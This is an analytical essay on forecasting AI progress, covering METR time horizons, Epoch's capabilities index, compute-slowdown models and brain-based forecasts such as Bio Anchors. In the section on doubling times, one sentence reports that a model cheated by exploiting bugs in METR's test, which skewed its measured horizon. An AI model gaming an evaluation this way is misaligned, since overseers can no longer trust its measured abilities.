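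OpenAI has proposed a version of loss as a public measure of progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, it published the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of its base models over time. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess, or at more dangerous abilities. A forecaster could therefore predict perplexity correctly and still not know what AI will be able to do at that level.

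That is a serious problem for any forecast that only predicts loss. It is less serious for a scale with meaningful units, and the best-known attempt at such a scale uses hours of human work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data, describe the procedure:

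1. METR writes tasks that a program can score automatically. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 of them, all related to software.
2. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, with about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid measurement and uses an expert's value.
3. Each model attempts the tasks on its own, usually several times. METR records success or failure and ignores how long the model takes.
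4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β.
5. The 50% horizon is the point where the log-odds are zero, so t = 2^(α/β). METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points.

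Suppose a model has α = 4.13 and β = 0.7. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.13/0.7), or about 60 minutes. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((4.13 − 1.39)/0.7), or about 15 minutes. At 95% the horizon is about 3 minutes.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that a graph using it does not address reliability. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate. Still, to a large extent, models consistently manage some tasks of a given length and consistently fail others, so a 50% horizon doesn't have to mean that a model is as unreliable as a coin toss. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, it got the same result every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if every run were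 an independent draw from the fitted curve. This consistency helps a user only if she can tell beforehand which tasks the model will manage.

Fitting a line through the time horizons is trend extrapolation, but the unit comes from an analogy with human workers. The analogy works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time. The method sometimes gives very different results in other fields. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually, and human time barely predicted whether models succeeded at video understanding.

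Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so contrived, and the human sample so small and biased, that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR acknowledges several differences from real work, such as automatic scoring and having no other agents to coordinate with or compete against. The two complaints affect forecasts differently. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. If the tasks leave out difficulties that grow with project length, the trend itself is misleading.

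### How fast the horizon doubles

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates fall between these two figures. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic gives roughly four months.

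The next table shows what these rates imply for a one-month horizon, counting a month as 167 working hours. It starts from the 12-hour horizon METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth a year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3x | April 2028 |
| 4 months | 8x | May 2027 |
| 89 days | 17x | January 2027 |

Part of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old task suite and 89 days with the new one. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. In March 2026, correcting a modelling error lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is less than six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months.

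The bigger difficulty was that the test suite had too few tasks that models still failed. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. For Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours", and it calls anything longer unreliable on this suite. Cheating adds further uncertainty, as METR (2026) found that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it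 treated runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test.

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. By early March, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours. She didn't take that figure literally, but she already thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

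METR addressed the ceiling in November 2026 with a new task suite, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and an updated plot (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The fast trend therefore seems to have continued after the switch to harder tasks. However, the new horizons are less certain than the old ones because the human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

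### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Any single set of tasks eventually becomes too easy. Epoch AI's answer is to join many benchmarks together in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anson Ho and colleagues described the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected score is

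score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases beyond that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone, choosing the combination that best reproduces those scores.

Two models that share no test can still be placed on the same scale if a third model shares a test with each of them. Suppose model A scores 50% on a medium test, model B scores 90% on that test and 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 90% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, a score of 90% puts a model ln 9, or about 2.2 points, above the test's difficulty. B is therefore 2.2 points above A, and C is 2.2 points above B, which puts C 4.4 points above A.

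The drawback of this flexibility is that the points have no meaning outside the index. GPT-5's score of 150 doesn't measure hours or any other unit, and Epoch could shift or stretch the whole scale without changing any prediction. Forecasters use the rate of change. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Growth was slower before the reasoning models of 2024, but according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the speed-up may be limited to work that is easy to check.

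Some forecasters convert index points back into hours. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the direct readings. Some agreement is expected, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

Beyond that range, the conversion can go wrong. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the model's jump in ECI into 2.86 doublings of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, which gave a 50% horizon of 87 hours. METR later measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, which is consistent with that estimate. But METR put the 80% horizon, which its suite can measure better, at only 4 hours. The 87-hour estimate was probably far too high, because it would make the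 model's 50% horizon 22 times its 80% horizon.

### What if compute slows down?

A trend line that plots capability against dates leaves out compute, chips and money. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) included these inputs and examined how METR's trend would change if developers could no longer expand their compute as quickly.

Their argument has four steps:

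1. A model's horizon depends on its effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A the algorithmic multiplier.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and the compute available for experiments sets the pace. Ideas also get harder to find. In the long run, A then grows at a constant multiple, k, of the growth in experimental compute.
3. Training and experiments each take a fixed share of total research compute. Effective compute therefore grows (1 + k) times as fast as total compute, measured in logarithms.
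4. Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates. In this model, that is possible only if a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, s.

Put together:

growth of horizon = s × (1 + k) × growth of compute

If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves. The forecast does not require separate estimates of s and k, because the past ratio of the two growth rates gives their combined effect.

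If step 4 is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same algorithms. The researchers tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. However, the researchers had inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line levelled off somewhat at the top. They call the evidence limited, which seems right.

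The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth stays near its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under this projection, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as simple extrapolation suggests. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. If the growth rate of the time horizon halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached in 2029 arrives one year late, in 2030, and one due in 2032 arrives four years late, in 2036. For any given task length, the 80% success milestone is delayed more than the 50% milestone because models reach it later, so more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

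The horizons measured since then change the dates more than they change the mechanism. If the horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach one month in spring 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only the milestones of many months or years.

The mechanism depends most on step 2, which treats experimental compute as the bottleneck. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research without much additional hardware. METR has since examined internal Anthropic data that bear on the assumption. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident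 that faster compute growth was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain.

If METR is right, horizons can grow faster without faster growth in compute, and the fixed ratio from 2019–2025 no longer holds at Anthropic. But Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

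### Missing compute figures and changing tests

To connect capability with compute, a forecaster needs both figures for the same models. Fabricio Costa set out to build such a forecast but audited the public data instead. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collects records on 62 systems up to August 2026.

| Systems in the sample | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
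|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| 35 open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers usually publish enough to work out the compute, but none of those in the sample has a METR horizon. The compute for the closed models METR tests is mostly unknown, and none of the sample's closed releases from 2026 has an estimate. Data are therefore missing for the period and the models that matter most for a forecast. Whitfill and colleagues avoided this problem by using OpenAI's total spending instead of compute figures for each model, but this limited them to essentially one company's history.

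Costa also compared METR's old and new test suites, using the seven systems with results on both. On a logarithmic scale, horizons rose 1.206 times as steeply on the new suite as on the old one (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old suite corresponded to growth of about 2.3x on the new one. This difference is almost exactly enough to explain the shorter doubling time since 2024, as 109 days divided by 1.206 is 90. Seven systems are too few for a precise estimate, but combining old and new METR results into a single series risks mistaking a change of test for a change in the rate of progress.

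Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR. If METR's tasks favour AI in some way, testing another 20 models on them won't reveal the bias, because those results will share it. Costa presents the collection as an audit sample, so the exact shares would differ with another selection of models. He argues that a forecast with a date should specify which version of a test it refers to and how the forecaster linked that version to earlier ones.

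### Does ten times longer mean ten times harder?

METR's logistic curve treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption. They used METR's results for 26 AIs but replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a curve, shared by all the AIs, that can be steep in some places and flat in others.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than those that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

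To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing tasks. Both of their models beat a standard logistic fit on all 12 measures of accuracy. METR had tried flexible curves before without success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate curve for each AI, which leaves much less data per curve.

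The correction matters most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of which date from the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far, but Jonas Moss argues on LessWrong that METR's data can't distinguish between different shapes of trajectory.

They also estimated each AI's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore work better as a scale of general ability, much like ECI, than as a measure of hours.

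This weakens forecasts of week-long or month-long horizons. The longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and a working month is more than five times that. For longer tasks, difficulty for AI may level off again, in which case the horizon would rise sharply with little real improvement, or it may increase more steeply and slow the horizon's growth. Extending the straight line to a month means guessing how difficulty for AI relates to human time beyond the range of the data.

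### From benchmark tasks to real research

In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at research work inside the companies. Naam compared these figures directly with the charts. At 80% success, he estimates a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark-based estimates he derives from ECI are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed METR's trend.

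The gap is smaller than those factors suggest. METR times people who are new to a project, and it acknowledges that experts who know the project may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of three to four times. The benchmark figure is also converted from ECI, the kind of calculation that gave 87 hours for Mythos.

The growth estimate depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough calculations that apply METR's logistic formula to those figures, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

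| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% values lie far outside the range of the two data points, so their close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly coincidence. But they show how OpenAI can report that success on long tasks has at least doubled while Naam sees a widening gap.

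OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed their choices as the agents improved, as iXBT notes. If staff now hand over harder work, OpenAI's success rates understate the agents' progress. METR avoids this problem by giving each model the same tasks.

A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR's November update found a similar divide between work that a program can check and work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring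 philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by checking the answers automatically, but they can't check in the same way whether a new research direction is good. A forecaster who uses the horizon to predict when AI will do a scientist's job has to assume that progress on work a program can check carries over to work that requires judgement.

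## How do forecasts from the human brain work?

Benchmarks only measure progress on work that researchers have turned into tests. Some forecasters instead set a target by analogy, using a biological anchor, which is usually an estimate of how much computation the human brain uses. They then extrapolate trends in computing to estimate when developers will reach that target.

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. He combined this estimate with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to predict human-level AI in 2029, as Ege Erdil recounts in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025).

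The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast in 1988, and its date has now passed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) describes how Moravec worked from the retina, whose computations scientists understood best, to an estimate of 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, about eight years earlier than he forecast, when Japan's Earth Simulator ran at about 36 trillion operations a second. But nothing close to human-level AI existed even in 2010, so his analogy with the brain gave the wrong date for strong AI.

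Both men estimated how much computation a brain needs to run. Today's models use far more computation in training than in answering any one question, so forecasting them also requires an estimate of how much compute it takes to produce a mind. Yudkowsky points out that Moravec could hardly have known this. In 1988, chess programs searched through possible moves and needed little training.

### The anchors in Cotra's report

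Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report is the most detailed attempt to estimate the training compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy had asked her to work out when human-level AI would arrive. She defined her target as a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. She then estimated how much compute it would take to train one with 2020 algorithms, and when a developer could afford that much.

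Comparison with the brain gives several answers to the first question, because "training" a brain could mean different things. Epoch AI lists Cotra's six anchors, with the median compute for each and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
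| Genome | A network as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much compute as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

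Cotra estimated the lifetime and evolution anchors by adding up computation. For evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Her initial median for the lifetime anchor was about 10²⁷ FLOP. She raised it tenfold because she thought it was too low, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. The initial figure also implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, had already used enough compute for transformative AI.

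The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight and work differently. Cotra took the brain's processing speed and asked how much training a neural network of that speed would need:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, or three to four words for a language model. The effective horizon length is how much data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. It is short for predicting the next word but might be months for running a company. The number of data points comes from scaling laws, which relate the size of a network to the data it needs.

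Yudkowsky quotes the report's figures as 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹³ training updates. Multiplying them by a horizon of 30,000 seconds, about eight hours, gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra used wide probability distributions, which she then adjusted, and her median for the medium horizon was ten times higher.

She said the horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty, since it could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds. Neuroscience can't narrow it down, because it depends on the task and the training method. Even a perfect measurement of the brain's computing speed would leave most of the uncertainty.

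### From a target to a date

To turn FLOP into years, Cotra extrapolated three inputs:

- **Spending.** After a rapid build-up to 2025, the amount that developers will pay for a training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.
- **Hardware price.** The price of a given amount of compute halves every 2.5 years or so, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
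- **Algorithmic progress.** The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years, down to a limit that depends on the anchor.

The limit on spending is itself an analogy, since Cotra based it on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

For each year, the model combines the three inputs into the largest affordable run and calculates the probability that the target is smaller. If each anchor were a single number, developers who could afford the equivalent of 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms would have reached the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, whose weights add up to 30%. With the full distributions, Cotra's model gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

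### What went wrong by 2026

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why that median now looked about twenty years too late. His answer, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecast inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but she left out the fact that training runs were getting longer. Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. Epoch later estimated about 200%, which means algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

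Physical compute had grown 3.6x a year and algorithms had improved 3.0x, so effective compute had grown about 10.7x. If algorithms had improved by only 30%, the figure would have been 4.7x. The short-horizon anchor shows how much this matters. It is nine orders of magnitude above GPT-3, rounding GPT-3's training compute to 10²³ FLOP, and the time to cover that distance is

years = 9 / log₁₀ (growth in effective compute a year)

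The first two rows of the next table use the rates Cotra assumed for spending and hardware after 2025, which multiply to 1.9x a year.

| Physical compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Nine orders of magnitude take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x a year | 1.3x a year | 2.4x a year | 23 years |
| 1.9x | 3x | 5.6x | 12 years |
| 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 13 years |
| 3.6x | 3x | 10.7x | 9 years |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone cuts the wait from 23 years to 12, and correcting physical compute alone cuts it to 13. Alexander's favourable verdict on Cotra's spending forecast covers only the build-up so far. Cotra expected spending to slow down after 2025, but Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow 3.5x a year. If they keep growing at close to that rate, her spending forecast will soon look poor as well.

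The medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. If training compute grows 2.4x a year from 2020, developers reach the anchor around 2050, close to the report's median. If it grows 10.7x a year, the same analogy gives 2031.

Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, which is 34 years of growth at 2.4x a year but only 13 years at 10.7x. However, growth of 10.7x a year is unlikely to last that long. Limits on power, chips and money would slow the growth of physical compute and lengthen the time between the anchors again.

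### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was so low

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a lower rate for a transformative model because it doesn't exist yet, so researchers can't work on it as directly as they can on a narrow benchmark.

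About a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from this adjustment, and the rest was already in the source. Alexander explains that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. The extrapolated part of Cotra's forecast also relied on a small analogy, which failed. She had to assume that progress on classifying images resembles progress towards transformative AI.

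A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation: social pressure may have more or less fixed the conclusion in advance, and if the figure for algorithmic progress had been higher, Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom to do this, since the study she used was the only suitable one available. The reader pointed out that in 2022 Cotra had moved her own median up to 2040 by making about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The model could therefore have produced other dates, but this doesn't show that anyone adjusted it to reach a comfortable answer, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could.

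### Has anyone tested the analogy?

The input that failed was extrapolated. Alexander also writes that the anchors fit well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go, but this impression doesn't test them. To test an anchor, developers have to reach it and see whether transformative AI follows.

By a rough calculation, developers have passed only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Five years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year multiply this by 243, which gives about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, or ten times the lifetime anchor's median. AI had not changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution by then, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra thought when she gave it a weight of 5%. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7x a year, developers will reach the short-horizon anchor in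 the spring of 2028. If AI still has not had that much effect by then, this would not refute the anchors that have most of the weight.

In a comment reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph identified a problem with Cotra's forecast that can be seen without waiting for the outcome. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of the time were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020.

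The model counts algorithmic progress from its base year, so it needs a target specific to that year's algorithms, which comparisons with kidneys and leaves can't provide. The same comparisons made in 2000 would have produced much the same target for the algorithms of 2000. Progress at 3x a year would then have lowered that target by more than nine orders of magnitude by 2020, yet a fresh calculation in 2020 would have given roughly the original target again.

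### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a steady rate regardless of how capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" adds a feedback loop in which AI takes over a growing share of research, so algorithms and chips improve faster, which produces better AI.

Davidson's central estimate was that training an AI able to do every economic task would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. He expected AI to automate some tasks much earlier. He estimated that going from 1% of tasks to 20% would take two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% would take another four. Some of the evidence for these estimates was again biological, such as how animal behaviour changes with brain size. The model's central scenario had full automation in about 2040. Alexander gives a median of 2043, ten years earlier than the same calculation gives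 without the feedback loop.

Crox's 2025 update moved the date to about 2030 with two changes. The first raised annual growth in effective compute from 2.5x to Epoch's estimate of about 12x, slightly above the figure in Alexander's comparison. This change alone brought full automation forward to late 2034.

Crox's second change was to the target. He assumed that the best systems of late 2024, with an effective compute of around 10²⁷ FLOP, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Using Davidson's distances, he then calculated that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than the original target. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for compute growth to slow as training runs became too expensive. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

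The first change corrects the same mistake as the post-mortem of Bio Anchors. The second removes most of the biology from the model, because the target now depends on a judgement about how much research AI could automate in 2024 instead of on the compute of a brain. Crox acknowledged that this judgement was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. The new date therefore shows how the forecast moves when someone updates its growth rates and replaces its anchor, and isn't evidence for or against the brain as a guide.

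### Erdil's case for the brain

Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, argues that forecasters should rely more on comparisons with the human brain. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. But for tasks that AI can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and people tend to assume that future systems will be like present ones, only better and cheaper.

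His evidence is a series of such assumptions. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that automating a task depended on a programmer being able to write explicit procedures for it, just before deep learning removed that requirement. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do at the time. It did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, all of which had become central by 2025. Someone who extended the trends for the listed tasks would have missed these advances.

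The brain, by contrast, proves that a physical system can do these tasks with limited resources. Erdil lists four things that should together be enough to build a neural network that can match it:

1. About 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the network.
2. About 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, since a person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30.
3. A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit set by the size of the genome, which a search costing far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP can find. Thermodynamics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done, which is where the second number comes from.
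4. As much data as a person takes in while growing up.

His training figure is at least a thousand times lower than Cotra's lifetime anchor because he assumes an algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers already have the compute and, for most tasks, the data, but they don't have such an algorithm.

Erdil turns this into a probability. He assumes that humanity has so far spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP on AI, and that the total needed to find the right algorithm could be anything up to 10⁴⁵. He spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in between, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. If cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search covers three of the remaining fifteen orders of magnitude:

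3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. A 10% probability by 2030 is modest for an argument that extrapolation is too cautious, but Erdil thinks the true probability is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The probability should be spread over orders of magnitude rather than plain FLOP, because an even spread over FLOP would put nearly all of it in the last order of magnitude before 10⁴⁵. But a spread over orders of magnitude can reasonably be uneven. Evolution searched blindly, whereas researchers know something about what they are looking for, so the answer may be more likely to lie near the bottom of the range. If the probability density falls in a straight line to zero at 10⁴⁵, the first three orders of magnitude contain 36% of the probability. If the density instead rises in a straight line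 from zero, because the brain's algorithm is hard to find, they contain 4%. The end points are the same in both cases, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the shape of the distribution.

The end points matter less. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP gives 16%, and ending at Cotra's 10⁴¹ for evolution gives 27%.

History provides only a weak check on Erdil's method. Training compute grew by about ten orders of magnitude between 2010 and 2022. If the cumulative total grew as much and ended at 10³⁰, someone using the method in 2010 would have forecast a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2022. It didn't arrive, but the same forecast implied a 60% chance that it wouldn't.

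The brain is therefore a good reason not to rule out abilities that current systems lack. But the date in Erdil's calculation depends on extrapolating a thousandfold growth in compute, and on an assumption about the search that no measurement of the brain supports. His argument may be more useful for predicting which abilities will arrive first. He expects AI to match people at scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution has had far longer to find efficient algorithms for perception and movement.

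### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should discard the biological numbers. In his essay, an imagined dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he argues that the date of human-level AI depends on the available computing power, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only available computing power can be forecast by extending a graph. He argues that the brain shows what evolution needed, but engineers work in a completely different way.

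Yudkowsky compares forecasts based on the brain's computation to forecasts based on its energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons clearly use energy in different ways. He argues that they also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation only seems more sensible because people know less about it.

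The obvious reason to compare AI with the brain on compute rather than wattage is that compute, unlike wattage, has a record of predicting AI performance. Epoch AI's summary of Bio Anchors says one reason to focus on compute is that many successful algorithms were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on a larger scale. That is a good reason to extrapolate compute, but it doesn't show that the extrapolation should stop at a number taken from the brain.

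Yudkowsky also ran the model backwards. If better algorithms only halve the compute needed every two to three years, researchers in 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 larger networks barely helped and deeper ones didn't work. The result is less absurd at the corrected rate of progress, since 3x a year over ten years means they would have needed about 60,000 times AlphaGo's compute. But if nobody knew how to train a deep network, no amount of compute would have been enough, and a model that treats knowledge as a multiplier on compute can't represent that.

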